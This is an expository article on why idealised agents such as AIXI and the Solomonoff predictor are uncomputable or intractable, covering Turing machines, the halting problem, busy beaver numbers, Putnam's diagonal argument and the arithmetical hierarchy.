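# Uncomputable and intractable agent models, and what they imply about AI capability

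## What do "uncomputable" and "intractable" mean?

An idealised agent is a mathematical definition of how a perfect reasoner would act, ignoring how much computation it would need to choose its actions. The best-known example is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 as a formal definition of general intelligence. AIXI starts in an unknown world, learns from what it observes, and always picks the action with the highest expected reward. Its definition fits on a line or two, but it is uncomputable, which means that no computer can run it. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, calls this the model's major drawback.

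A perfect agent can be defined, but nobody can run it. Some idealised agents could be run in principle, but only with an absurd, though finite, amount of hardware. These are usually called "intractable". An agent is "uncomputable" if no program can produce its actions correctly in every situation, whatever machine the program runs on and however long it runs. The two failures look much the same in practice, but they support very different conclusions about AI.

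### Turing machines

An algorithm is a finite list of instructions that a person or a machine can follow without judgement or guesswork. This definition is enough for showing that an algorithm exists, since one can write the algorithm down, but showing that none exists takes a more precise definition. Alan Turing supplied one in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936). He showed that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every statement of first-order logic (the standard formal language of mathematics), whether the statement is provable. To show this, he had to define what a mechanical procedure can do, and he took as computable those numbers whose decimals are "calculable by finite means".

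The device he described, the Turing machine, has a tape of squares that each hold one symbol, a head that scans one square at a time, a finite number of internal states and a finite table of rules. Each rule applies to one combination of state and scanned symbol, and specifies which symbol to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. For example, a machine that starts in state 1 on a blank tape needs only two rules to print 010101… forever. In state 1, it writes 0, moves right and enters state 2. In state 2, it writes 1, moves right and returns to state 1. Turing also showed how to build a universal machine, which takes the rule table of any other machine as part of its input and imitates that machine step by step. Modern computers are universal in this sense, except that their memory is limited.

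A function is computable if some Turing machine gives the right output for every input after a finite number of steps. The definition sets no fixed limit on the machine's tape or running time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* entry explains that with such limits, a function might fail to count as computable merely for lack of paper. Some computable functions are out of reach in practice, since they may need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could provide. Because the definition allows unlimited resources, negative results are very strong. An earlier edition of the entry says that a function lies beyond Turing machines "not because of a lack of spatio-temporal resources" but because the machines lack the machinery to compute it. No finite amount of extra hardware would make such a function computable.

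All this depends on the Church–Turing thesis, the claim that Turing machines can compute anything that any step-by-step procedure can. Nobody can prove it, since it links a formal notion to an informal one. But several independent definitions of computability define exactly the same set of functions, and no one has found a counterexample.

### The halting problem

The standard example of an uncomputable problem is the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program will ever stop. Running the program gives an answer only if it stops. A program still running after a trillion steps may stop at the next step or run forever.

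*Turing Machines* (De Mol, 2018) gives the popular proof that no program can always tell, from a program's code and input, whether it will halt. Suppose such a program, H, exists. Given the text of any program T and an input, H always finishes and correctly prints either "halts" or "loops". We could then use H to write a short program, D, that takes the text of T and runs H to find out what T does with its own text as input. If H prints "halts", D loops forever; if H prints "loops", D stops. Now suppose we run D on its own text. If D stops, H must have printed "loops", and if D runs forever, H must have printed "halts". H is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

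This argument doesn't depend on a computer's speed or memory, so improving either can't get around it. It rules out a single method that can tell, for every program, whether that program stops. People can and do prove that particular programs stop, and for any finite list of programs there is a table of correct answers that a small computer could store.

(The halting problem is a later reworking, incidentally. As De Mol notes, Turing's machines were supposed to print the endless digits of a real number, so a well-behaved one never halts. He proved that no machine can tell, for every machine, whether it will ever print a given symbol, which comes to nearly the same thing.)

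### Computable but too expensive

Computer scientists measure the running time of an algorithm by counting its steps as a function of n, the size of the input. Running time is polynomial if it grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, and exponential if it grows like 2ⁿ. For n = 100, an n² algorithm takes 10,000 steps, which a machine that does a billion steps per second finishes in a hundred-thousandth of a second. An algorithm with 2ⁿ steps would take the same machine about 40 trillion years. Faster hardware only slightly increases the size of input an exponential algorithm can handle. In the same time, a machine a thousand times faster can run the 2ⁿ algorithm on an input only ten units longer, because 2¹⁰ is about a thousand, while it can run the n² algorithm on an input some thirty times as long.

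Three classes of yes-or-no problems come up often in this context:

- P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time.
- NP contains the problems where every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. (Checking a completed sudoku grid is quick, even where finding it was not.)
- PSPACE contains the problems that some algorithm solves with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

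P lies inside NP, and NP lies inside PSPACE. Most researchers expect the three to differ, though nobody has proved even that P is smaller than PSPACE. Every problem in these classes is computable, because a machine with limited memory has only finitely many possible memory states, so it either answers within exponential time or repeats itself forever.

Planning, which any agent has to do, can be computable or uncomputable, depending on how much the agent sees and whether its plans have a length limit. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) collects the known results. If the agent knows how its environment works and can see the environment's full state, planning is P-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in P but still tractable. If the agent sees only part of the state, deciding whether any plan of limited length beats a given expected reward is PSPACE-complete.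 Without the length limit, the problem is undecidable, the usual term for a yes-or-no problem that is uncomputable.

Chess is a good finite example. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) pointed out that a machine could in principle play perfectly by considering every sequence of legal moves to the end of the game. Every game must end, because the rules declare a draw after a long enough stretch without a capture or a pawn move. Working back from the final positions, the machine could then label every earlier position as a win, a draw or a loss. Shannon put the number of legal moves in a typical position at about 30, so a move by White and a reply by Black give roughly a thousand possibilities. Forty such pairs give 10¹²⁰ variations. Shannon wrote that at one variation per microsecond, the first move would take over 10⁹⁰ years, though his own figures give about 10¹⁰⁶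 years. A dictionary that listed the best move for every position would need some 10⁴³ entries.

Perfect chess by exhaustive search is therefore computable but infeasible. The 10¹²⁰ figure applies only to that method, and later programs reduced it enormously by skipping lines of play that cannot affect the result. To reduce the computation, Shannon proposed searching only a few moves deep and scoring positions roughly (9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight, 1 for a pawn, with small corrections for mobility and weak pawns). This would not guarantee perfect play, but he hoped it would produce "a tolerably good game".

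### Three readings of "unlimited computing power"

Leike and Hutter open by asking how one could solve AI with infinite computation. "Infinite computation" can mean at least three things, and what one could solve depends heavily on which meaning applies.

An intractable problem may require a very large but finite machine. If each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe could examine a billion chess variations per second, Shannon's exhaustive search would still take more than 10²³ years. But for any single case of a computable problem, some finite machine is large and fast enough to solve it in an afternoon. No machine of any size or speed can solve the halting problem in all cases.

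More generously, it may mean a machine that instantly does any finite number of steps the user names. It would immediately play perfect chess, solve any problem in NP or PSPACE, and compute any computable function. It would not compute any other function, because it only removes the waiting. If a program has not stopped after the chosen number of steps, the user still doesn't know whether it ever will, and can only name a larger number.

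This reading requires the number of steps to be named in advance. If the machine instead instantly finished any program that would eventually finish, with no number named, a user could solve the halting problem. She could start any program and wait one second, and if no answer appeared, she would know that the program never stops. That is a fact about infinitely many steps, so this machine would do more than finite work.

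The remaining reading is a machine that completes infinitely many steps. An accelerating Turing machine takes half a second for its first step, a quarter for the next, an eighth for the one after, and so on, so it has finished them all after one second. It can find out whether an ordinary program halts by simulating the program and marking a reserved square if the program stops. The program halts if and only if the square is marked after one second. De Mol lists accelerating machines among several models that go beyond the Turing-computable functions, along with oracle machines, which can consult an imaginary device for answers they could not compute. The general name for such machines is "hypercomputers". Infinite computing power still comes in different levels, because a hypercomputer can settle the halting problem for ordinary computers but not for machines of its own kind. The argument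 with H and D works just as well if both of them are hypercomputers.

Whether physics allows a hypercomputer is a separate question. De Mol mentions a result that the halting problem would be solvable with finite resources if there were closed timelike curves, which are paths through spacetime that lead back into their own past. The existence of such curves is highly speculative, and nobody has built a hypercomputer or has a workable plan for one.

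### The Solomonoff prior

Hutter remarks that unlimited resources would make chess and the hardest problems in NP trivial, but not driving a car or surviving in nature. Everyone knows what a chess program should compute, but it is hard even to state the problem of surviving in nature precisely. He offers AIXI as a precise statement of that problem. It combines a rule for predicting what will happen with a rule for choosing what to do.

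The rule for predicting goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s. The Solomonoff prior assigns a probability to every finite string of data x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p for which U(p) begins with x.

Here U is the reference machine, a universal Turing machine that prints its output from left to right and never erases it. A program p is a string of zeros and ones, |p| is its length in bits, and U(p) is what U prints when it runs p. The sign Σ means "add up". The sum counts a program only up to the last bit U needs to print x, so adding unused bits to a program does not count it again. A 10-bit program that prints x adds 1/1,024 to the total, and a 20-bit program adds about a millionth. Equivalently, M(x) is the probability that U prints something beginning with x if coin tosses supply its program.

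The probability that the next bit is 1, given the data x so far, is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x with a 1 added at the end. Suppose the data consist of 01 repeated five hundred times. A very short program prints that pattern for ever, as the two-rule machine above does, and it adds a large amount to M(x0). Programs that print the same thousand bits and then break the pattern with a 1 have to specify where the break comes, so they are longer and add much less to M(x1). The prior therefore strongly favours 0 as the next bit without ruling out 1. This is a quantitative version of Occam's razor, and the probabilities depend on the choice of U, because a program that is short in one machine's language may be long in another's.

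This scheme is attractive because it assumes so little. Its predictions converge to the correct ones if some computable probability distribution generates the data. Leike and Hutter also cite a bound on its errors. If a predictor given the true distribution would make E errors, Solomonoff's method makes at most E + O(√E), where O(√E) is an excess that grows no faster than a constant times the square root of E.

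M is not quite an ordinary probability. M(x0) and M(x1) can add up to less than M(x), because some programs print x and then nothing more.

### AIXI

AIXI puts this kind of prediction to work in an agent that acts. Time runs in cycles. In cycle t the agent chooses an action aₜ, and the environment returns a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation oₜ and a reward rₜ, a number. The agent lives for m cycles. Its rule for choosing is

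aₜ = arg max(aₜ) Σ(eₜ) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [rₜ + … + rₘ] · ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ)

where

ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ) = Σ 2^(−|q|), summed over all programs q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) begins with e₁…eₘ.

In the second line, each program q is a possible world. It takes the agent's actions as input and prints the percepts that follow, and what it prints in any cycle may depend only on the actions up to then. The Greek letter ξ (xi) is the Solomonoff prior with actions added. It stands for the total weight of the worlds that would produce the percepts e₁…eₘ in response to the actions a₁…aₘ, and the double bar separates the percepts from the actions.

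In the first line, the square bracket holds the sum of all rewards from the present cycle to the last. Σ(eₜ) sums over every percept that might come next, and max(aₘ) takes the best action available in cycle m. The dots stand for the same alternation in all the cycles between. "Arg max" means the action that achieves the maximum, not the maximum itself. Chess programs that follow Shannon alternate between their own best move and the opponent's best reply, whereas AIXI replaces the opponent's reply with a weighted average over what the world may do. The past percepts and actions are fixed, so their weight is the same for every action being compared and there is no need to divide by it. Leike and Hutter use a slightly more general version, which allows random environments and can replace the fixed lifetime with rewards that count for less the later they come.

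In each cycle, AIXI uses its complete history of actions and percepts to discard every program that would have produced different percepts. It weights the remaining programs by length, giving the shortest the most weight. For each available action, it calculates the total reward it can expect across the worlds these programs describe, assuming it will keep choosing the best actions afterwards. It takes the action with the highest total and receives a new percept, which rules out more programs in the next cycle.

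As a simplified example of this weighting, suppose that one cycle remains and only two programs fit the history, one of 10 bits and one of 12. The shorter program gets four times the weight of the longer, so their shares are 0.8 and 0.2. In the shorter program's world, going left earns a reward of 0.2 and going right earns nothing. In the longer program's world, left earns nothing and right earns 1. The expected reward is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for left and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 for right, so the agent goes right, even though left is better under the shorter program. AIXI does the same calculation with infinitely many programs.

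These two lines contain both kinds of difficulty. The alternating max and Σ describe a tree of possible futures. With ten actions, ten percepts and sixty cycles to go, the tree has 100⁶⁰ = 10¹²⁰ branches, which is Shannon's number for chess. Searching the tree is intractable but finite, so a machine that could do any finite number of steps at once could finish it. The sum over programs is uncomputable, because some programs run forever without printing the next percept, and no general method can distinguish them from programs that are merely slow.

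## Why can no computer run AIXI exactly?

Two arguments show that no computer can calculate the program weights AIXI needs to choose an action. The first uses the halting problem to explain why the obvious way of adding up the weights never finishes. The second, from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, applies to every method, because no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. Both are easiest to follow for pure prediction, where the agent only watches a string of bits.

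### Programs that may never print

The obvious method is to run all programs in parallel. A computer can't start infinitely many programs at once, but it can run the first program for one step, then the first two for two steps each, and so on, so that every program eventually gets as many steps as it needs. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes adding 2^(−|p|) to a running total whenever a program p finishes printing the data x. The total never falls, and it converges to M(x). M is therefore lower semicomputable, meaning that a program can approach it from below, but the user can't tell how much more will be added to the total.

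Suppose the programs found so far that print x and then a 1 have a total weight of 0.020, and those that print x and then a 0 have a total weight of 0.010. Programs with another 0.015 are still running and have not printed enough to count for either bit. (The example ignores all other programs.) To make the two probabilities add up to 1, Solomonoff divided each weight by the sum of both. The prediction for 1 is therefore 0.020/0.030, or about 0.667, for now. What it should be depends on the programs still running:

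- If they all go on to print a 1, it rises to 0.035/0.045, or about 0.778.
- If they all go on to print a 0, it falls to 0.020/0.045, or about 0.444.
- If none of them ever prints another bit, 0.667 was right all along.

Mixed outcomes give values in between. No general method can tell programs that run forever from slow ones, so the prediction may already be exactly correct while the computer still can't rule out 0.444 as the right value.

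This kind of uncertainty can change what AIXI should do. If one cycle remains and the agent earns a reward of 1 for naming the next bit correctly, it should name 1 on the present figures. But if all the unresolved weight went to 0, the totals would be 0.025 for 0 and 0.020 for 1, and it should name 0.

### How long the wait can be

The computer can't solve this problem by giving each program of n bits a time limit of, say, 2ⁿ steps and dropping it if it hasn't printed the next bit by then. The busy beaver numbers, which the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, show why no time limit that a program could calculate is always long enough.

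The busy beaver number S(n) is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with n states and two symbols can take before it stops, starting on a tape of zeros. Machines that never stop don't count. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves that the fifth is 47,176,870. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a machine that runs for this long in 1989. In 2024, bbchallenge, an online collaboration whose contributors mostly have no academic post, finished proving that no other five-state machine runs longer and then stops. The proof covers 181,385,789 machines, and Coq, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, has verified it. General-purpose methods settled all but 13 of the machines, and those 13 needed individual proofs that they never stop. One of them behaves chaotically for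 more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps before it falls into a loop.

For six states, only a lower bound is known. It is best written with double arrows, where 10↑↑n means a tower of n tens, each the exponent of the one below it. 10↑↑2 is ten billion, 10↑↑3 is a 1 followed by ten billion zeros, and 10↑↑4 has far more digits than the observable universe has atoms. According to bbchallenge's *BB(6)*, a wiki page that tracks the problem, the record machine, discovered in June 2025 by a contributor known as mxdys, stops after more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.10 steps. This bound is a tower of tens whose height is itself a tower of tens, and the height of that second tower is a tower of slightly more than eight tens.

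The true value of S(6) may be larger still. At the end of October 2026, the collaboration's list had 608 six-state machines, counting equivalent machines once, that nobody had proved either to stop or to run forever. The Russian news site iXBT reported in *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности для 11 машин* (2026) that a system built on Google's Gemini model had found and formally proved rules for the behaviour of 11 six-state machines. The rules skip many steps at once, but nobody yet knows whether any of the 11 machines stops.

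The rule table of a six-state machine has 12 entries with 25 options each, so it fits into 56 bits, or seven bytes. On a reference machine that reads such tables directly, a seven-byte program can run for the record time above and then produce output that affects the calculation. The computer cannot ignore these short programs just because few of them will matter. If the shortest program known to fit the history is 500 bits long, a 56-bit program that also turned out to fit would outweigh it by a factor of 2⁴⁴⁴.

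No program can compute S, because it would let us solve the halting problem. To find out whether an n-state machine ever stops, we could compute S(n) and run the machine for that many steps. If it were still running after that, it would never stop. The same method would work with any computable function that is always at least as large as S(n), so no such function exists either. Aaronson (2021) writes in *Striking new Beeping Busy Beaver champion* that computing anything that grows as quickly is equivalent to solving the halting problem.

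We can also show directly that S outgrows every computable function f. For any such f, we can build a machine that writes the number n on its tape, computes f(n), and then counts up to f(n) before it stops. Writing n takes roughly as many states as n has binary digits, about 20 for a million, and the rest of the machine is the same size for every n. Once n is large enough, the whole machine has fewer than n states but runs for more than f(n) steps, so S(n) is larger than f(n). This holds whether f(n) is 2ⁿ or a tower of n tens. The same reasoning applies to programs measured in bits, so any computable time limit based on a program's length will sometimes cut off a program that would have printed output later.

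This shows only that the obvious method fails. The prediction is a single number, and a cleverer method might find it without determining what each program will do.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

Putnam ruled out the cleverer way in 1963, in a critique of Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a short modern version. We would like a universal predictor to meet two conditions:

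- It is reliable: on every sequence of bits that some program can print, its probabilities for the bits that actually come next converge to 1.
- It is computable: some program works out its probabilities.

No computable predictor converges on every computable sequence. For any computable predictor, a program can generate a sequence on which it fails. At each step, the program runs the predictor on the bits so far and outputs a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 0.5. Such a bit always exists because the two probabilities add up to 1. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor never gives the actual next bit a probability above 0.5, so it never converges.

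For example, Laplace's rule of succession is a simple predictor that adds one to the number of ones seen so far and divides by the number of bits plus two. If we choose 0 whenever there is a tie, the construction goes like this:

| Bits so far | Predicted probability of 1 | Bit chosen | Probability the predictor gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
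| 010 | 2/5 | 1 | 2/5 |
| 0101 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 01010 | 3/7 | 1 | 3/7 |

The result is 010101…, about as simple a pattern as there is, and Laplace's rule never learns it because it only counts.

We can easily patch the rule by giving 90% probability to a continued alternation as long as the bits have alternated from the start, and otherwise using Laplace's rule. The construction now begins with 00, which breaks the alternation at once, and continues 110101…, so the patched predictor fails on 00110101… instead. We could patch the predictor again, but the construction would then produce another sequence it fails on. The construction requires only that a program can run the predictor, so it works equally well against neural networks, statistical methods and any combination of them. Randomising doesn't help either, because the construction can estimate the predictor's probabilities by simulation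 and choose the less likely bit.

The Solomonoff predictor M learns every computable sequence, so it cannot be computable. Leike and Hutter's version of the proof compares two bounds on the value M assigns to a sequence. Suppose a program could compute M, and a 1,000-bit program generates the sequence built against it. That 1,000-bit program alone contributes 2^(−1000) to the value, however much of the sequence has appeared. But each bit of the sequence at least halves the value, so after 1,001 bits it is at most 2^(−1001), a contradiction.

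Changing the weights doesn't make the predictor computable. Sterkenburg considers a simpler predictor that averages over all computable probability distributions, with any positive weights. It is also reliable on every computable sequence, so it is uncomputable for the same reason.

Solomonoff, and later Leonid Levin, found a partial solution. They included programs that may stop printing among the hypotheses, and the weighted sum over this larger class belongs to the class itself. A diagonal argument against the class fails because the program it would need to contradict may print nothing. Using this larger class makes M lower semicomputable. But prediction requires dividing one value of M by another, and as the approximations to both rise, their ratio can rise or fall.

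Sterkenburg shows that the resulting predictions are not even lower semicomputable. If they were, a program could produce rising estimates of each probability. Another program could then write ones until some estimate shows that the probability of another 1 is above one half, write a 0, and repeat. Each run of ones ends, because an endless run would be computable and the predictor would eventually learn it. The whole sequence is therefore computable, yet the predictor gives each of its infinitely many zeros a probability below one half. Its predictions are only limit computable: a program's successive answers converge to them without indicating when they are close. If the predictor is given a halting oracle, the same construction produces a sequence that a machine with the oracle can print but the predictor can't learn.

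AIXI's ξ is also uncomputable, because when the actions are fixed in advance, ξ becomes a predictor that learns every computable sequence of percepts, which no program can do. Leike and Hutter's *On the Computability of AIXI* proves that AIXI's choices of action are uncomputable as well. A version of Putnam's argument applies to other agents too. For any computable agent with two actions, there is a computable world that runs the agent's program to determine its next action and rewards only the other action. The agent never earns a reward in that world, although another program written for it would earn one every time.

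### How complex a general predictor must be

A sequence built to defeat a predictor may be an unfair test of it, because natural processes are unlikely to simulate the predictor. A more modest goal would be a computable predictor that learns all reasonably simple sequences, even if it fails on some contrived ones. Shane Legg studied this possibility as a doctoral student of Hutter's. His thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), calls the practical methods derived from the universal theories "a mere shadow" of them, and asks whether researchers had yet to find the right method or had run into a more basic limit.

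Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, measures the complexity of a sequence or a predictor by the length of the shortest program for it. He allows predictors unlimited time, memory and data, and counts a sequence as learned if the predictor eventually stops making mistakes. The program that prints the sequence built to defeat a predictor is the predictor plus a few extra lines, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. Every simple predictor therefore fails on some simple sequence. So a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n.

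Legg also proves that predictors of about this size exist. Let h be the number of programs of up to n bits that print forever. To predict the next bit, a predictor that is given h runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until h of them have printed enough to reach that bit, then follows one that agrees with the data so far. Eventually only the h endless programs can have printed that much, and the predictor stops making mistakes. Writing down h takes little more than n bits. Although h exists for every n, no program can compute it for every n, because knowing h would let us answer a whole family of halting questions, and even unlimited data can't supply it.

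No short, elegant program does what the Solomonoff predictor does, even for sequences of limited complexity. How much this matters depends on which sequences require a complex predictor, and Legg shows that they are all extremely slow to compute. One fixed, quite short predictor learns every sequence for which some program prints the first n bits in fewer than 2ⁿ steps for all large n. After seeing n bits, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps and predicts with the first one whose output matches the bits seen so far. The same holds with any faster-growing computable limit in place of 2ⁿ.

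Learning to predict a world that produces its data within some such limit is therefore computable, but it would take far too many steps to be practical. Legg's short predictor would need about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps to predict bit 101. If the world's limit is known, the obstacle is intractability, and uncomputability arises only if the predictor must also cover slower sequences.

Legg's last theorem limits what mathematicians can prove about general predictors. For any consistent formal system that can express claims of the form "this program learns every sequence of complexity up to n", there is a number m such that nobody can prove any of these claims in the system when n is above m. Suppose a program searches through all proofs in the system until it finds a proof of such a claim for a given n, and then prints the predictor. The search program is short. It contains the rules of the system and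 the number n, which takes only about 20 bits for n = 1,000,000. But the predictor would have a complexity of about n, and a short program can't print something whose shortest program is long. So for large n the search never succeeds, which means that no such proof exists.

Legg estimates that m would be around 1,000 bits, or about 125 bytes, for reasonable choices of formal system and reference machine. He concludes that mathematics cannot be used to discover very powerful predictors and that their development must become mainly experimental. The theorem is a little weaker than that, because it does not rule out writing such a program without being able to prove what it can learn. It also does not rule out proofs about narrower abilities, such as learning every sequence that a fast program can print.

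### Probabilities for mathematical statements

Putnam also wanted an inductive logic to have a language rich enough for science. Such a logic assigns probabilities to statements, including mathematical ones. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) ask whether any assignment of probabilities to the statements of arithmetic can be computable.

Mercier and colleagues begin with a standard framework that gives every true statement of arithmetic a probability of 1 and every false one a probability of 0. No formula of arithmetic can define such probabilities, because it would also define arithmetical truth, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible. It follows that no program can compute them. They attribute this to a rule called the Gaifman condition, which forces these probabilities when combined with the framework's other axioms. The rule sets the probability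 that some number has a property to the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of the numbers up to n has it. It seems harmless, and it follows from the assumption that the ordinary whole numbers are all the numbers there are.

They then replace the rule with weaker conditions. A statement must have probability 1 if it is provable from the usual axioms of arithmetic, and if two statements provably exclude each other, the probability that one or the other is true must be the sum of their probabilities. Some limit-computable assignments meet these conditions, but no computable one does, and none is even semicomputable from above or below. A program that computed such probabilities could be used to settle every statement of arithmetic. It would go through the statements one by one and keep either the statement or its negation, whichever it first found to have a positive probability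 together with everything kept so far. At least one of them always does. The result would be a complete and consistent list that includes all the theorems, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no program can produce one.

This limit depends on the strong requirement that the reasoner be certain of every theorem from the outset, however long its proof. It applies even if the reasoner does not weight programs by length or predict bits. Mercier and colleagues suggest relaxing the requirement, perhaps so that a reasoner only has to conclude B once it has learned both A and that A implies B. They leave open how to define computable probabilities for a reasoner that learns logic in this way.

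## Can ever larger computers approach AIXI?

No computer can run AIXI exactly, but larger computers might get closer to it. That requires a program whose successive answers converge to AIXI's choices. Whether such a program exists depends on how we count rewards in a world that may end, and on whether the agent must take the best action or just one that is nearly as good.

### The arithmetical hierarchy

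Logicians rank uncomputable questions by how often "there is" and "for all" alternate in them. The basic ingredient is a claim that a computer can check, such as a claim about what a program does in its first k steps. Here is one example for each of the first three levels:

- "This program stops" means that there is a number k such that the program has stopped after k steps.
- "This program prints forever" means that for all numbers t there is a number k such that the program has printed t symbols after k steps.
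- "This program prints forever on at least one input" means that there is an input i such that for all t there is a k such that the program, given i, has printed t symbols after k steps.

This ranking is the arithmetical hierarchy. A question at level n is Σₙ if it starts with "there is" and Πₙ if it starts with "for all". (Σ is only a label here, not a summation sign.) The three examples are therefore Σ₁, Π₂ and Σ₃. Negating a question swaps the two phrases, so "this program never stops" is Π₁. A question that we can state both ways at level n is Δₙ.

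The Δ₁ questions are the computable ones. A computer can answer them by searching for evidence of a "yes" and evidence of a "no" at the same time, because it will find one or the other in finite time. For a Σ₁ question, such as whether a program halts, the search is guaranteed to succeed only if the answer is "yes". For a question like "does this program print forever?", watching the program settles nothing while it is still running, because it may print a million symbols and then no more, or start printing again after a year of silence.

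A problem is Σ₁-hard if a solution to it would answer every Σ₁ question, and hardness at the other levels is defined the same way. Every Σ₁-hard problem is uncomputable, because an algorithm for it would also solve the halting problem.

### Limit computability

The halting problem is uncomputable, but a computer can converge on the right answer for any given program. It starts with the answer "runs forever", simulates the program, and switches to "stops" if the program stops. The answer changes at most once and is right from some point on. But as long as the answer is "runs forever", the user can't rely on it.

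A function f is limit computable if there is a program φ whose answers φ(x, k) converge to f(x) as the stage number k grows. Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, call φ an anytime algorithm, because the user can stop it at any stage and take its current answer. That answer is close to f(x) if φ has run long enough, but the user doesn't know whether it has. The limit-computable functions are exactly the Δ₂ functions, and an ordinary computer can't approach any function higher in the arithmetical hierarchy. Leike and Hutter require any ideal of a perfect agent to be limit computable, because otherwise it would be useless in practice.

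A lower semicomputable function, such as the Solomonoff prior M, has computable estimates that only rise toward its true value. If it also had computable estimates that only fall toward that value, we could run both until they were as close as we liked, so the function would be computable. M has no such falling estimates, and its predictions are only limit computable.

Leaving out the programs that print x and then stop printing would turn M into an ordinary probability, up to a constant factor, but it would also make the prior harder to compute. Whether a program counts would then depend on whether it prints forever, which is a Π₂ question. Leike and Hutter prove that, for at least one reference machine, the resulting prior is not even limit computable.

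### Where AIXI falls

One version of AIXI has a fixed lifetime, and another lives forever but discounts later rewards. A plan's expected reward also has two definitions. The iterative value function counts rewards only in futures where the world lasts for the agent's whole horizon, which means forever in the discounted version. The recursive value function counts every reward the agent receives before the world ends.

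Leike and Hutter classified all the combinations in 2015. In the table, "at least" marks the hardest class of questions they show the agent must be able to answer, and "at most" marks a level that is certainly high enough.

| Version of AIXI | Exactly optimal | ε-optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative, discounted | at least Π₂-hard, at most Δ₄ | at least Π₂-hard, at most Δ₃ |
| Iterative, fixed lifetime | at least Σ₁-hard, at most Δ₃ | at least Σ₁-hard, at most Δ₂ |
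| Recursive, either kind | at least Σ₁-hard, at most Δ₃ | at least Σ₁-hard, at most Δ₂ |

An ε-optimal agent always stays within a chosen margin ε of the best achievable expected reward. The lower bounds in the table hold for specially built reference machines. For an arbitrary machine, Leike and Hutter prove only that exactly optimal AIXI is uncomputable.

So these proofs rule out limit computability for only one version, iterative AIXI with discounting, and only on a suitable reference machine. The exactly optimal recursive version is uncomputable and at most Δ₃, but the proofs leave open whether it is limit computable. The same is true of the exactly optimal iterative version with a fixed lifetime.

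This matters because the usual summary makes a stronger claim. According to the abstract of the journal article, *On the computability of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (2018), AIXI "is not limit computable, thus it cannot be approximated using finite computation". But the article adopts the recursive definition as the right one, and its table of results gives only the weaker lower bound for that definition. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives the same bounds and makes the same general claim. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats the claim in a footnote, though it adds that ε-optimal AIXI with an infinite horizon is limit computable.

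### Ties between actions

Leike and Hutter give ties between actions as one reason why AIXI is so hard to compute. Suppose the agent can go left or right, both actions are really worth 0.6, and a program produces better and better estimates of the two values:

| Stage | Estimate for left | Estimate for right | Better so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5000 | 0.5500 | right |
| 2 | 0.5750 | 0.5500 | left |
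| 3 | 0.5750 | 0.5875 | right |
| 4 | 0.5938 | 0.5875 | left |

If this continues, both estimates converge to 0.6, but the choice between the two actions never settles. If right were really worth 0.601, the swapping would eventually stop. Someone watching the estimates can't tell the two cases apart, because a very small difference looks like a tie for a very long time. It doesn't matter which of two tied actions the agent takes, but it is hard to find out that they are tied.

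Ties between actions are a problem even when the agent has nothing to learn. Suppose it knows exactly which computable world it is in, and this world never ends. It can then compute the value of every action to any precision, so an ε-optimal policy is computable, where a policy is a rule that assigns an action to every history. But the best upper bound that Leike and Hutter give for an exactly optimal policy is limit computable, one level above computable, because calculating two values to finite precision can't confirm that they are equal.

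To show how hard ties can be, they build a world in which the agent's choice answers a Π₂ question. The world picks a program at random and tells the agent which one it is, then picks an input that it keeps hidden. The agent can take a safe action, which gives a reward of 1 in every later cycle, or a gamble, which gives the same rewards if the program stops on the hidden input and none otherwise. The gamble is as good as the safe action only if the program stops on every input. The choice of an agent that always gambles in a tie therefore reveals whether the program stops on every input.

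This difficulty is rather artificial. An agent that always took the safe action would earn just as much in this world and would have nothing to work out. The Π₂ question arises only because the agent is required to gamble when the actions are tied. AIXI differs from this agent because it averages over all worlds, and other worlds may favour one of the two actions and break the tie. Leike and Hutter leave open whether any reference machine gives iterative AIXI infinitely many ties, and whether any gives it only finitely many. If there were only finitely many, a program could store them in a list, and the upper bound would be lower.

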